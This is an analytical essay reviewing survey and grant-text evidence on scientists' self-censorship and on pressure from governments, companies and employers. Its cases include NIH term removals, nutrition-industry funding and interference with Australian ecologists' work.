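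In the SciOPS survey, 63% of scientists had warned members of their team about the risks of international travel. *Funding Cuts, Public Trust, and AI Dominate Concerns for Physical Scientists* (McKenzie, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 2,000 members of physics and related societies. Among those living abroad who had planned to attend a scientific meeting in the United States, 59% had changed or cancelled their plans because of visa and immigration policy. Missing a conference means fewer people hear the work, but it is not self-censorship.

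Among the political scientists surveyed by Bright Line Watch who held back, the most common fear was harassment, online or in person (64%). Others feared professional penalties such as losing a job or a promotion (48%), legal sanctions (26%), violence (19%) and social exclusion (16%). The survey did not offer the loss of a grant as a separate answer. That may matter little in political science, but biologists whose laboratories depend on NIH funding would probably have listed it among their main fears.

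By late 2025, 21 states had laws limiting how universities could teach subjects such as race and gender. In those states, 29% of researchers in the Ithaka S+R survey said they had avoided research topics because of state law or policy. Compared with social scientists, education researchers had more than twice the odds of having avoided a topic for this reason, researchers in nursing and allied health had about twice the odds, and mathematicians had little more than a third of the odds. Men were less likely than other respondents to report avoiding a topic.

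The state laws that Ruediger and colleagues describe are mainly about teaching, so many of the researchers who avoided a topic may have gone further than the law required. Some may not have worked under such a law. If nobody outside the 21 states had avoided a topic, more than two-thirds of all respondents would have to have worked there to produce the overall figure of 20%, which is unlikely. Researchers elsewhere may have been preparing for laws that their own states had not passed.

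### What word counts can show

Counting words in grants avoids the problems surveys have with response rates and memory. Scientific American's *Government Scientists Are Censoring Themselves*, an opinion article from Trump's first term, cites the best-known example, National Public Radio's finding that "climate change" appeared 40% less often in the titles and summaries of NSF awards in 2017 than in 2016. The article's writer, Jacob Carter of the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, presents the fall as likely self-censorship.

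Self-censorship might explain a fall in the number of awards that use the phrase "climate change", but the same fall can happen in at least three ways. Suppose an agency receives 200 applications about climate change in one year and funds 50, all of which use the phrase. The next year, only 30 awards use it.

| | Applications about climate change | Share funded | Awards about climate change | Awards using the phrase |
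|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| Second year, if applicants change their wording | 200 | 25% | 50 | 30 |
| Second year, if fewer scientists apply | 120 | 25% | 30 | 30 |
| Second year, if the agency rejects more of them | 200 | 15% | 30 | 30 |

In the first of these scenarios, scientists disguise their work, and in the second, some may have abandoned it. In the third, they don't censor themselves, but the agency has changed which applications it funds. Researchers could tell the scenarios apart if they could also read the rejected applications, but the public databases contain only awards.

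In 2025 NIH required changes to the text of projects it had already chosen. Xie and colleagues followed grants that continued from one fiscal year to the next without a new competition. The 2024 summaries of 5,461 of these grants contained at least one of the 235 terms, and a year later 39.7% of those summaries contained none. In the previous year, 4 of 5,242 summaries had lost all their terms. Neither fewer applications nor a different choice of projects can explain the change, because these were the same projects and they kept their funding. Xie and colleagues could not see who had made each edit. But NIH had ordered such edits, and 27.8% of summaries lost every term when the award came on time, compared with 54.6% when it came more than 90 days late.

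The apparent timing of such changes can also mislead. Xie and colleagues found that, among awards NIH issued before 20 January 2025, 22.8% of flagged summaries had changed, against 0.8% of unflagged ones. They infer that someone revised the summaries after the awards went out, so an entry dated November 2024 may contain wording from months later. They also cite earlier work by Mehta and Jena in which similar terms began to decline in NIH abstracts in late 2024, before the executive orders of January 2025. That decline may reflect later revisions rather than anticipation.

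It is uncertain whether the research itself changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic group. The edits changed something substantive, such as an aim or an outcome, in 49 projects and only the wording in 20. But clinical trials linked to edited grants were only slightly more likely to have stopped by September 2026 than those linked to unedited grants (4.5% against 2.5%), and the difference could be due to chance. The edits did distort NIH's record of its spending on minority health. The agency's software calculates that total from the summaries, and many projects dropped out of it when their summaries no longer named a group, although NIH was still funding them.

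Rewording offered less protection to studies of sexual and gender minorities. NIH terminated, at least temporarily, 46.7% of awards that named these groups, compared with 4.8% of all awards. The gap remained large after Xie and colleagues controlled for the number of flagged words in each award. To be safe, a scientist in this field may have to change the research topic as well as the title.

Rohner and colleagues come closer to isolating self-censorship because they studied working papers, which economists usually post before submitting to a journal. No federal rule governs the wording of these papers, even if a federal grant paid for the research. The team collected 28,081 papers posted between January 2020 and June 2026 and compared authors at US universities that get an above-median share of their research money from the federal government with authors at universities that depend on it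 less. After January 2025, the share of papers with a flagged word about gender, race or the environment in the abstract fell by 2.7 percentage points in the first group relative to the second. If the policy had made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in forty. The fall is considerable, since only about 11% of the papers had such an abstract.

The gap persisted when Rohner and colleagues removed papers that acknowledged federal funding, so the terms of individual grants do not explain it. They acknowledge that pressure from university managers might, although controlling for universities' public retreats from DEI made almost no difference. However, the effect shrinks to 1.2 points and is no longer statistically significant when they classify each economist by his or her own university instead of classifying each paper by where most of its authors work. It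 is also unclear how much of the fall came from economists disguising their subjects rather than dropping them. About half came from papers whose main question concerned gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists dropped subjects as well as words. But economists at the more dependent universities used fewer flagged words about the environment while apparently writing about the topic as often as before.

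### Obeying a rule and anticipating one

Three respondents to the American Society of Naturalists' survey reported problems with wording related to diversity. One, who studied aggression in fish, "was required" to remove DEI language from an abstract. Another was "being advised" to cut the word "diverse" from a proposal, though the research was about biodiversity. The third left "diversity" out of a public summary for NSF without being told to, having heard of grants attacked for containing the word "trans".

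The first of these scientists obeyed an order, which is suppression by whoever gave it rather than anticipatory self-censorship. The third self-censored because of a prediction, but made it after visible attacks on other people, so this was a chilling effect. The second falls between them, like the investigators who took wording advice from NIH staff after 2003. All three could truthfully tell a survey that they had edited the wording of their work out of concern for the consequences. Figures such as SciOPS's 55% probably include people in each position, in unknown proportions.

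Complying with a known rule is not anticipatory self-censorship, but in 2025 researchers often could not tell what the rule was. NIH issued 65% of the flagged continuing grants after the court had struck down its directives, and it later described renegotiated titles and abstracts as terms of the award. A scientist who deleted a word in July 2025 might have been following a valid condition, following an invalid one, or guessing. Self-censorship is clearer when people apply a rule to work it plainly does not cover, as the economists did if they reworded working papers to fit a list meant for grants.

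Some deletions may also withhold little. Between 2015 and 2024 the share of new NIH awards containing at least one of the 235 terms rose from 6.4% to 15.8%, and Xie and colleagues found a similar rise among scientists who held grants throughout. They suspect that many of these words reflect when a proposal was written more than the kind of research it described. A scientist who added "underrepresented" to please one set of officials and removed it to please the next has not suppressed a finding. Applicants who drop DEI programmes because the government openly won't fund them are not censoring themselves either. Neither argument applies to the biologist who cannot write "diverse", or to the scientists in the SciOPS survey who abandoned a topic because they feared for their careers.

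Silence that no rule requires is easiest to find outside grant applications. In February 2025 Rebekah Tromble, a social scientist at George Washington University, started a programme to advise scientists and journalists who face intimidation. She told Science for *Trump’s ‘fear factor’* (2025) that she announced it quietly because she feared publicity would put its funding at risk. In an earlier case, in December 2016, before Trump first took office, the CDC called off a conference on climate change and health that its staff had been planning for months. Georges Benjamin, who was due to give a keynote speech, called this a "strategic retreat" before an incoming president who had described climate change as a hoax. The CDC mentioned only its budget priorities.

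## Health and nutrition researchers and the funders of their studies

Much of the pressure on US scientists in 2025 was public, through executive orders and leaked lists of words. A funder of health research can also press a scientist privately over a single study, in an email about the draft or a meeting about the conclusions. About a fifth of respondents in two surveys of health researchers said they had experienced such private pressure. There is much less evidence on how many gave in, and almost none on how many changed their work before anyone asked.

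### Pressure on the authors of published trials

For *He who pays the piper calls the tune* (2021), McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues searched the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews of medical evidence, for reviews of attempts to improve people's health by changing their diet, exercise, sexual behaviour, smoking, drinking or drug use. They found 42 such reviews and used them to identify 208 trials published since 2007. They asked one author from each trial, by telephone or online, how the funder had behaved when the results were due to come out, and received replies for 104 of the trials.

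The questionnaire described seven kinds of pressure, and authors could answer "not at all", "a little" or "substantially". The table counts everyone who answered "a little" or "substantially".

| What the funder did | Authors who reported it |
|---|---|
| Showed reluctance to publish results it considered unfavourable | 9 |
| Asked for conclusions that better suited its interests | 6 |
| Delayed the results until a better time, such as after an election | 5 |
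| Tried to discredit members of the research team | 4 |
| Asked the author to leave out unfavourable findings | 3 |
| Discouraged the author from presenting the results to interested groups | 3 |
| Demanded changes to methods or analysis that would favour its interests | 2 |

Six of the 104 authors who responded skipped all seven questions. Of the other 98, 18 (18%) reported at least one kind of pressure. McCrabb and colleagues give non-response bounds of 9% and 59%. For the upper bound, they assume that funders had pressed all 104 authors who never replied, but they count the six who skipped the questions as not pressed. Counting those six as pressed too raises the upper bound to 128 out of 208, or about 62%.

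All seven questions are about the funder's behaviour, not what the author did next, so an author who refused to change a word would give the same answer as one who rewrote the conclusions. The 18% measures suppression and attempts at it, not self-censorship. It may also include some very mild pressure, because "a little" reluctance counts, and McCrabb and colleagues did not ask whether a reluctant funder had tried to stop the paper or had only complained. Every trial in the sample had been published, so no funder had completely suppressed any of them, although some may have delayed or softened the report.

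The survey could not detect the worst cases, because a trial that a funder kept out of the journals would not have appeared in a Cochrane review. McCrabb and colleagues also suspect that some authors concealed pressure because they feared the funder, and they conclude that 18% is an underestimate. They may be right, but authors with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would have inflated the figure.

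### Giving in to pressure

In an earlier Australian survey, conducted in August 2006, Yazahmeidi and Holman asked 302 public-health academics at 17 universities about government interference, including its outcomes. Sixty-four respondents (21%) said that a government agency had suppressed their own research, in a total of 85 instances (Holman 2008, *An end to suppressing public health information*). According to McCrabb and colleagues, the question covered five and a half years and 46% of those invited replied. They also cite a similar figure from a survey of Canadian federal scientists. Their own 18% refers to one trial per author, so it suggests more frequent pressure than the Australian 21%.

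Among the affected Australian researchers, 48% believed the government had targeted their work because it drew attention to failings in health services. In another 26% of cases the research concerned the health of a vulnerable group, such as refugees or Indigenous Australians. Agencies most often sanitised the results, or delayed or prohibited publication.

Government attempts to suppress research succeeded in 87% of instances, by Holman's account, and left the public uninformed or with a false impression. In many cases the agency had supplied the data, commissioned the research on condition that it controlled the release, or had its own employees on the team, so the figure is not the share of researchers who give in to government pressure. An academic whose contract gives a ministry a veto cannot publish over its objection, even if she is willing to resist. People are also more likely to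 remember an attempt that worked than a request they brushed aside, so the survey probably missed many failed attempts.

Successful suppression can affect important decisions. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former British judge, into delays in publishing government-commissioned research. Sedley observed that Parliament had made a critical decision about a minimum price for alcohol without key findings, because the Department of Health had deliberately delayed them. The researchers in such a case may have wanted to publish.

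The best-known figure for how many scientists give in to pressure from funders comes from a survey of US scientists with NIH funding, which Brian Martinson and two colleagues conducted by post in 2002 and published in *Nature* in 2005. More than 3,200 early- and mid-career researchers answered, according to Dagani (2005), in *Naughty Scientists*. Of these, 15.5% said that pressure from a funder had led them to change a study's design, methods or results in the previous three years. This was the most common of the ten behaviours that the survey team classed as most serious.

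This question does not separate bad reasons for changing a study from good ones. The microbiologist S. Gaylen Bradley objected in a letter in ASM News, *Scientists Behaving Badly*, that changing a study's design is very different from changing its results, and that federal agencies often insist on particular methods for scientific reasons. Martinson partly agreed, telling Dean (2005), a reporter for The New York Times, that the question did not distinguish between changing a design because a government panel had safety concerns and changing it to give a company the results it wanted. He still thought that the 15.5% "had to have some sense" that they were admitting to something improper.

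He has a point, because the question mentioned pressure and appeared in a list of misdeeds. But few of these scientists seem to have altered their data, since only 0.3% admitted in the same survey to falsifying or "cooking" it. More than 0.3% may have yielded to pressure, because someone who tones down a conclusion to please a sponsor may not think of that as cooking data. Most of the 15.5% had probably changed how they did a study, and nobody knows how many of those changes made the study worse.

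A Norwegian survey with a nearly identical question produced a much lower figure. For *Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (2021), Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues emailed their survey to 31,206 people in 2018, nearly the country's whole research community. About a quarter responded. Of the 7,134 who answered this question, 4.4% said they had changed a study under pressure from funders or other stakeholders in the previous three years. The two surveys differ in country, period and discipline. Martinson's respondents worked in biomedical fields and had federal grants, whereas the Norwegian sample included the humanities. Kaiser and colleagues also suggest that many of their respondents may have depended little on outside money. When the Norwegian survey asked how problematic the practice was, 94% called it quite or very problematic, so admitting to it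 may have been uncomfortable.

A researcher who came under heavy pressure but refused to change anything would answer "no", so Kaiser and colleagues aren't justified in interpreting the 95% or so who answered "no" as researchers who had not been pressured. The next table shows how four researchers would answer the two kinds of question if they were honest.

| What happened | Did the funder press you? | Did you change the study under pressure? |
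|---|---|---|
| The funder objected and she refused to change anything | Yes | No |
| The funder objected and she changed the study | Yes | Yes |
| She expected an objection and changed the study first | No | No |
| The funder had no objection and she changed nothing | No | No |

The researcher in the third row has practised anticipatory self-censorship and the researcher in the fourth row has had no trouble, but their answers are identical, so neither McCrabb's survey nor Martinson's could distinguish them.

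### No reports of pressure from companies

McCrabb and colleagues found that no author reported pressure in a trial funded only by a company or only by a philanthropic organisation. McCrabb told Times Higher Education, for its article *Government funders ‘suppressing health research’* (2021), that the team had expected such reports to come mainly from researchers with industry funding. The article opened by stating that government agencies, particularly in democratic countries, were "far more inclined" to bury findings than companies or philanthropies.

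The survey included hardly any such trials, so it cannot support that comparison. McCrabb and colleagues do not report the number, but it can be worked out from their percentages. They left trials with several types of funder out of their comparisons. The percentages by region imply that 74 trials remained: 30 from North America, 24 from Europe, 9 from Oceania and 11 from elsewhere. Of these, 68 or 69 were funded by government research agencies or other government bodies, or named no funder, which leaves five or six for companies and philanthropies combined.

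A zero in so small a group proves very little. Let p be the true share of trials in which a funder presses the author, and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance that none of the authors has anything to report is

(1 − p)^n

The table applies this formula to six trials.

| True rate of pressure | Chance of no reports in six trials |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 18%, the rate in the whole survey | 30% |
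| 28%, the rate for government bodies other than research agencies | 14% |
| 40% | 5% |

If companies and philanthropies had pressed authors at the same 18% rate as funders in general, there would still be about a 30% chance of no reports from six trials. By the usual 5% standard, the absence of reports rules out only rates of about 40% or more. Ruling out a rate of 18% would take 15 trials with no reports, and ruling out 5% would take 59. The evidence is weaker still for companies alone. If they funded three of the six trials, the chance of no reports from those three would be 54% at the 18% rate.

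Companies may also have been involved in the trials that McCrabb and colleagues set aside. Three authors whose trials had several types of funder reported pressure, and the published results do not identify which funder applied it. The claim about democratic countries is also poorly supported. Authors in full democracies reported pressure at almost the same rate as authors elsewhere (19% and 18%), and only about 11 trials came from outside full democracies.

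It is uncertain whether pressure differs between types of government funder. Authors funded by ministries, local councils and similar bodies reported pressure more often than those funded by dedicated research agencies (28% against 19%), perhaps because a ministry that runs a health programme cares more about a trial's results than a research council does. But after adjustment for other differences between the trials, the odds of pressure in the first group could have been anywhere from less than half to twelve times those in the second.

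### Why a company might not need to press

Some experienced trialists say they have seen companies interfere. For *Influence and management of conflicts of interest in randomised clinical trials*, Østengaard, Lundh and colleagues (2020) approached 52 researchers who had each worked on at least ten trials, and interviewed 20. Eight of the 20 had been involved in a trial that they believed someone had tried to influence because of a conflict of interest. One described a company that saw disappointing data early, when it was not supposed to, and then stopped supporting the follow-up. Another said a company refused to hand over the database after a trial ended early because the drug was harming patients.

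These interviews cannot show how common such behaviour is, because Østengaard and colleagues found most of the participants through personal contacts and other interviewees. But the interviews make it unlikely that McCrabb's zero, if it is not due to chance, reflects a general reluctance among companies to interfere.

#### Contracts

A sponsor that can veto publication does not need to argue about a draft. The Conversation's *When big companies fund academic research, the truth often comes last* describes an early-career academic who could not publish the results of her clinical trial because her supervisor had signed a contract that prevented it. This was suppression by contract, and nobody had to pressure her when the results came in. If her trial was never published, a survey like McCrabb's could not include it.

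Contracts are a poor explanation for a difference between companies and governments, however, because governments use the same clauses. Holman complained that Australian agencies offered researchers take-it-or-leave-it contracts that gave the agencies a right of veto. In *Suppression clauses in university health research*, Kypri (2015), who later worked on the McCrabb survey, described a government contract that would have let the agency own all the intellectual property, prohibit publication and close the project without notice. The agency called the contract standard, but gave up all three clauses after long negotiations with the researchers. The university would probably have signed the original. One of Østengaard's interviewees had also been through "long and hard contract negotiations" with health departments that wanted to be able to veto papers.

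A contract can also protect researchers. Some of the trialists insisted on a full copy of the data, or let the company correct facts in a manuscript but not change the interpretation. Companies that accept such terms may put less pressure on researchers because they have fewer opportunities to do so.

#### The choice of partners

Companies can also avoid conflict by choosing whom and what to fund. One trialist told Østengaard and colleagues that sponsors "have a certain answer that they want", and added, "I have never felt pressured into getting that answer." But the trialist's group conducted only trials that might answer the questions industry wanted to ask, and the trialist thought the biggest conflicts arose over which studies got done. The trialist also remembered a company that had not wanted the team to publish results showing that an approved drug was harmful, so a researcher can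 apparently feel free of pressure in general while remembering a clear instance of it.

Researchers also choose which sponsors to work with. One interviewee refused to take part in what they called "rent-a-doc trials", in which the company writes the protocol, analyses the data and hands tables to the academics. Another accepted no money from drug companies because "it allows me to speak freely". If the researchers most likely to quarrel with sponsors avoid them, those who remain will have fewer quarrels, and a survey of company-funded authors will record less pressure.

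Selection of this kind involves self-censorship only if a researcher stops proposing a trial she thinks is important because its result might lose her the company's next contract. The interview with the trialist who "never felt pressured" does not show whether that had ever happened.

#### Anticipation

A researcher who knows what the sponsor hopes to find can avoid an argument by choosing a comparison, outcome or wording that the sponsor won't object to. Østengaard and colleagues collected one story that may be an example, although it concerns a colleague of the interviewee. A trial had found that a treatment did not work. One of its academic authors, a specialist in the treatment, kept suggesting reasons why the trial might have missed the effect, and withdrew as an author when the others refused to put them in the paper. The interviewee attributed this to the large sums a company paid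 the specialist's department for training, which a negative trial might have endangered.

The interviewee did not mention any request from the company. If the interviewee's explanation is correct, the specialist predicted a loss and tried to soften a finding to prevent it, which is anticipatory self-censorship. But the interviewee was on the other side of the dispute and could only guess at the motive. The specialist may have believed in the treatment and thought the trial was flawed, in which case this was an ordinary scientific disagreement.

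#### Real independence

Some companies may not interfere with the researchers they fund. Nakkash, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *Attitudes and practices of public health academics towards research funding*, surveyed public-health academics in five world regions. Of 166 respondents, 33 had received money from a company in the previous five years, most often a pharmaceutical company. Some had obtained results unfavourable to the sponsor, and most of these said they had published them without delay. This is direct evidence of independence, but it comes from very few people, and only 2.3% of the 7,337 academics invited completed the survey. The evidence also covers only unfavourable results that researchers had already obtained, not any studies they had designed to avoid such results.

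The absence of complaints about companies could reflect unusually good behaviour, unusually effective control, or five or six uneventful trials. None of the surveys collected the evidence needed to distinguish between these explanations. Reading the contracts would show how many sponsors had a veto. Comparing early protocols and drafts with the published papers would show what changed, and investigators could then ask why in interviews.

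### Favourable findings in nutrition journals

Research on food companies has focused on what scientists publish when a company is involved. *The characteristics and extent of food industry involvement in peer-reviewed research articles* (2020) examined articles from ten leading nutrition journals in 2018. About 13% of them disclosed food industry involvement, as did 28% of those in *The Journal of Nutrition*. Of the articles with industry involvement, 56% reported findings that favoured the industry's interests, compared with fewer than 10% of a random sample of the others.

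The difference is large, but much of it could come from what the studies are about. Companies pay for research on products they sell. A study of vitamin levels in hospital patients may have no bearing on any product, so it can hardly favour one. The articles without industry ties probably include many such studies, which would lower their share of favourable findings even if researchers in both groups were equally candid.

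A company can also get favourable results by funding studies it expects to succeed. Suppose a yoghurt maker has unpublished evidence that one of its ten products lowers cholesterol, and it pays a university to run a trial of that product. The researchers design the trial properly, find that cholesterol falls and report everything. Their article counts as favourable to industry, although they held nothing back. An article could be counted the same way if a researcher dropped an awkward result for fear of losing the next grant, or if a sponsor used a veto or picked a weak comparison.

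Other comparisons suggest that funding matters much less. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis in which industry-funded studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than other studies, and research on grains accounted for most of the gap. However, a positive finding is not necessarily favorable to the funder. For example, a trial funded by a soft drink manufacturer can produce a statistically significant result that the drink causes weight gain.

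An older comparison is less affected by differences in topic because all the studies concerned drinks. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study than when no company had. Thirty-five of the publications reported on interventions, including trials in people. Industry was the sole sponsor of 16 of these, and none had unfavourable results. Seven of the other 19, which had mixed funding or none from industry, had unfavourable results.

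The zero here is informative because the group is larger and the comparison group has a high rate. If funding had made no difference and the seven unfavourable results had fallen at random among the 35 studies, all seven would have landed among the 19 about once in 130 times. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the absence of unfavourable results, although it could easily explain the absence of complaints in McCrabb's survey. The pattern does not establish the cause. The sponsors may have funded only safe questions, kept unfavourable results out of print or worked with people who shared their hopes.

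### Influence that the researcher does not notice

Marion Nestle, a nutrition scholar at New York University and a prominent critic of food-company funding, argues that funding usually influences researchers unconsciously, most fully in her book *Unsavory Truth* (2018). This influence requires neither threats nor dishonesty, because recipients favour the sponsor without intending to or realising it.

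For example, a nutritionist with a grant from a cereal company might compare eating the cereal with skipping breakfast, although she could have compared it with eating eggs. She might measure concentration in the late morning, when people who have eaten nothing are likely to do badly. She would publish a favourable result because it seemed right to her, but recheck the analysis if a disappointing result seemed odd. She could defend each decision, and she would never think about her next grant. If asked, she would honestly say that the company had not pressed her and that she had held nothing back.

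Like the researcher who has absorbed a funder's distaste for a topic, she has not censored herself, because she has withheld nothing she thinks is sound. The public may still get the same one-sided evidence that deliberate self-censorship would have produced. If Nestle is right about most recipients, a survey could find almost no self-censorship in a field whose results heavily favour its sponsors.

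Her explanation also has a weakness, because no testimony from funding recipients could count against it. Those who say that funding influenced them would support it, and those who deny any influence would fit it too. Testing it requires evidence other than researchers' own accounts. For example, reviewers who did not know who had funded each study could judge whether company-funded studies used weaker comparisons. Some trialists already treat unconscious influence as a practical problem. One told Østengaard and colleagues that most people run trials because they believe in the treatment, and that the best protection is a design that limits the effect of such beliefs. This trialist's group concealed who was getting which treatment in almost all its trials.

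In Nakkash and colleagues' survey of public-health academics, 73% saw a potential for bias in at least six of seven aspects of company-funded research, including its design, analysis and results, yet 54% favoured accepting company money. Among those who had to raise more than half of their salary from grants, 73% were in favour, compared with 46% of those who did not have to raise any of it. Dependence on grants may make people more tolerant of company funding, or tolerant people may be more likely to take such jobs. However, the association was no longer statistically significant after Nakkash and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics.

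Researchers who defend food-company funding object when critics use general patterns to judge individual scientists. *Conflicts of Interest in Nutrition* (2024) argues that some critics treat anyone with industry ties as contaminated, whatever the nature of the tie or the quality of the work, and it recommends judging the science instead of the scientist. It points out that specialists in food safety, ingredients and processing are bound to have more contact with companies than other nutritionists do. It also argues that a lack of industry ties doesn't prove a scientist is impartial, since the scientist may just work on something companies don't need.

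This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a study because of who paid for it, and it is consistent with the objection to comparing articles on different topics. But judging each study on its merits cannot reveal bias in the choice of which studies to run. Even if all 16 company-funded drink studies were done competently, a reader who checked them one at a time would never learn that sponsors had avoided the questions most likely to embarrass them.

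Defenders also point to practical benefits. *Advice to early career nutritionists* (2025), by someone who has worked in both universities and the food industry, mentions access to expertise, facilities and interesting research questions. It adds that many public funding schemes encourage or require partnerships with companies. A nutritionist's colleagues may therefore disapprove of industry work that one of her funders wants her to do.

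### The reputational cost of taking the money

Fiona Gillison, a health researcher at the University of Bath, describes this disapproval in *Reflections from a casualty of the food industry research funding debate* (Gillison, 2019). Early in her career, a senior colleague invited her to join an international study of childhood obesity funded by the Coca-Cola Foundation. Senior researchers often accepted such money, her university encouraged it and leading journals published the results. The team's contract guaranteed its independence in designing, conducting and disseminating the study. By her account, the funder respected the contract, and the team worked and published as it would have on any other project.

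The penalty came from other academics. Some told her she should never work on obesity again. Others thought she might endanger the careers of students who published with her, or that her future research would carry an unacceptable risk of bias no matter who funded it. Gillison calls this "a profound and very nearly career-ending blow".

Nestle could reply that Gillison would not have noticed any influence, and Gillison's testimony cannot settle that. Her testimony does show that a researcher can expect to suffer consequences for accepting company money as well as for offending a company. Critics may see these consequences as a useful deterrent. They could argue that colleagues who refuse to work with her are protecting their own independence. Gillison says she understood why some would not want to collaborate, but she objected to the lasting judgement on her integrity.

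Nutritionists disagree about whether to accept food-industry funding, so either choice can offend somebody. In *Building consensus on interactions between population health researchers and the food industry* (2019), 43% of the researchers surveyed agreed that researchers should not accept food-industry funds, as did 70% of the other stakeholders, who included policy officials and journalists. Several participants said the decision depended on the company or on how well the project managed conflicts of interest. One researcher in Guatemala said they would refuse money from a company whose products harmed people's health, and gave Coca-Cola as the example.

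A nutritionist censors herself if she abandons a study she thinks is sound because only a company would pay for it and she expects her colleagues to shun her for taking the money. If she can study the same question with public money, turning down the company's grant out of the same fear is not self-censorship, because she gives up no question or finding. Gillison believes that some valuable research funded by the food industry might never have happened without that money, but she does not estimate how much.

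She also says that the moral tone of the debate creates a climate of shame and drives discussion out of public view. Researchers who have taken company money may then hesitate to defend the practice publicly, or even to describe how it worked, and the field loses evidence about both good and bad sponsors. McCrabb's questions would not detect this silence because they cover only funders. Gillison was already head of her department when she spoke out. She wrote that, without agreement across the field, she did not feel able to decide for her own doctoral students whether they should accept such funding.

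## Environmental scientists in universities, government and industry

The health researchers described pressure from their funders. Environmental scientists may also face it from employers, because many work for government departments or for consultancies that developers pay to assess sites. In an Australian survey, government and industry scientists reported far more interference from their employers than academics did. Three-quarters of all respondents had at some time stayed out of a public debate, but few had held back a paper.

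### Interference by employers in Australia

Driscoll, Garrard and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences of information suppression in ecological and conservation sciences*, surveyed ecologists, conservation scientists and related professionals online between October 2018 and February 2019. Of the 220 people who completed the questionnaire, 88 worked in universities, 79 in government and 47 in "industry", a loose label for a group in which 55% were environmental consultants and 32% worked for non-governmental organisations. The team uses "suppression" for both self-censorship and interference by others, but asked about them separately. The table shows the answers about interference and respondents' views of the restrictions.

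| | Government | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their organisation had unduly modified their work | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Their organisation had banned them from communicating publicly on a subject they knew about | 52% | 38% | 9% |
| They thought the constraints on communication were excessive | 61% | 34% | 16% |
| They thought it reasonable to require approval for public communications | 47% | 73% | 68% |

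The questionnaire defined undue modification as a substantive change that plays down, masks or misleads about environmental impacts. About 27 people in government, 14 in industry and 4 in universities reported it. The question about bans is broader and covers some ordinary arrangements. For example, a department that sends every journalist to its press office counts as banning its scientists from communicating publicly, even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

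Driscoll and colleagues warn that their respondents, like those in the Finnish surveys, selected themselves, so the results cannot show what proportion of ecologists have faced constraints. They advertised the survey through the Ecological Society of Australia's website, newsletters, social media accounts and annual meeting.

Comparing employers is somewhat safer, because a tendency for aggrieved people to reply would raise the figures in all three groups. Aggrieved civil servants may have been more likely to reply than aggrieved academics, since an anonymous questionnaire is one of the few places where a civil servant can safely complain. But the difference would have to be very large to turn equal rates into 34% in government and 5% in universities.

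The academics may still have been less free than the table suggests. Both questions about interference referred to "your organisation", so an academic whose outside funder had rewritten her report could truthfully answer no. In the survey of prevention trials, which included questions about funders, 18% of authors reported pressure. A university may also act in a funder's interest. One academic proposed an article about the impacts of mining and found that the university "didn't like the idea" because it received money from the mining company.

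The subjects respondents felt unable to discuss varied with their employer's business. Industry respondents were the most likely to report constraints on discussing the impacts of mining (38%, against 15% of academics). Government staff were the most likely to report constraints on discussing logging (27% against 8%) and climate change (24% against 5%). Threatened species were the most common restricted subject in industry (56%) and government (46%). One government respondent wrote that staff often could not talk about the true impacts of a threat to wildlife, especially if the government was doing little about it. Among academics the most common subject was feral animals (35%), which is harder to connect with a university's interests.

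### Silence in public debate and silence in papers

The 75% figure for respondents who had held back comes from a single question, which Mukherjee, Garrard and colleagues (2020) reproduce in the survey's published dataset. Respondents said whether they had ever "opted-out" or otherwise practised self-censorship by not contributing to public information or debate, despite a clear opportunity. The question covered their whole career and did not specify a motive, so a botanist who once turned down a radio interview because she knew too little about the subject could answer yes.

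Those who had opted out then ticked the kinds of communication involved. Traditional media accounted for 36% and social media for 35%, compared with 9% for conference presentations and 7% for peer-reviewed papers. Driscoll and colleagues do not say what these are percentages of. They are probably shares of all ticks rather than of respondents, because respondents could tick several boxes and the results of a similar question about undue modification make sense only that way. Internal communications accounted for 29% of the answers to that question, but only about 21% of respondents had reported any undue modification.

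How many people the 7% and 9% represent can be roughly estimated. About 165 respondents had opted out. If each ticked at least one box, there were at least 165 ticks. There were at most about 458, because with any more, the 36% for traditional media would represent more than 165 people. So 12 to 32 people (5% to 15% of the sample) had held back a paper, and 15 to 41 (7% to 19%) had held back a conference presentation. Whatever the exact numbers, respondents reported silence in traditional media about five times as often as silence in papers.

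The unclear base also caused a mistake in the team's summary for The Conversation, which stated that almost 60% of government respondents had reported undue modification of internal communications. Only 34% of them (27 people) had reported undue modification of anything, so the figure cannot be a share of all government respondents. It fits 16 of those 27.

Silence is more common in the media than in papers, probably for several reasons. A scientist can decline an interview without doing much harm to her career, but she needs publications to get jobs and grants. A newspaper article is also more likely than a journal article to annoy a minister or a client. Some respondents probably had few papers to withhold, because 27% of the government group worked in policy or management and many of the industry group were consultants. The survey did not ask who wrote papers, so the rate among those who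 did could be higher than 5% to 15%.

Most of the silence involved the media, so a headline saying that three-quarters of environmental scientists censor themselves would wrongly suggest that they hide their findings. A headline using the 7% would be too reassuring, because a finding that appears only in a specialist journal may never reach the voters and officials who could act on it. The survey also covered only communication, not the choice of what to study, so it would miss scientists who avoid a subject from the start and therefore have no paper to hold back.

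In *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, an interview study of researchers in Sweden, one of the reported disruptions to research was delayed publication because of an expected backlash. Such a delay is anticipatory self-censorship if no threat came first, and a survey that covers only withheld papers could miss it.

### Reasons for holding back

Driscoll and colleagues also asked respondents how much each of 14 influences constrained their public commentary. Academics most often agreed that they were afraid of how the media would represent them (76%) and of being drawn beyond their expertise (73%). Stress came next (55%), followed by fear for their funding (53%) and uncertainty about the limits of their expertise (52%). Government staff most often named senior management (82%), workplace policy (72%), the minister's office (63%) and middle management (62%). In industry, the main influences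 were the media (60%), being drawn beyond their expertise (49%), senior management (43%) and workplace policy (43%).

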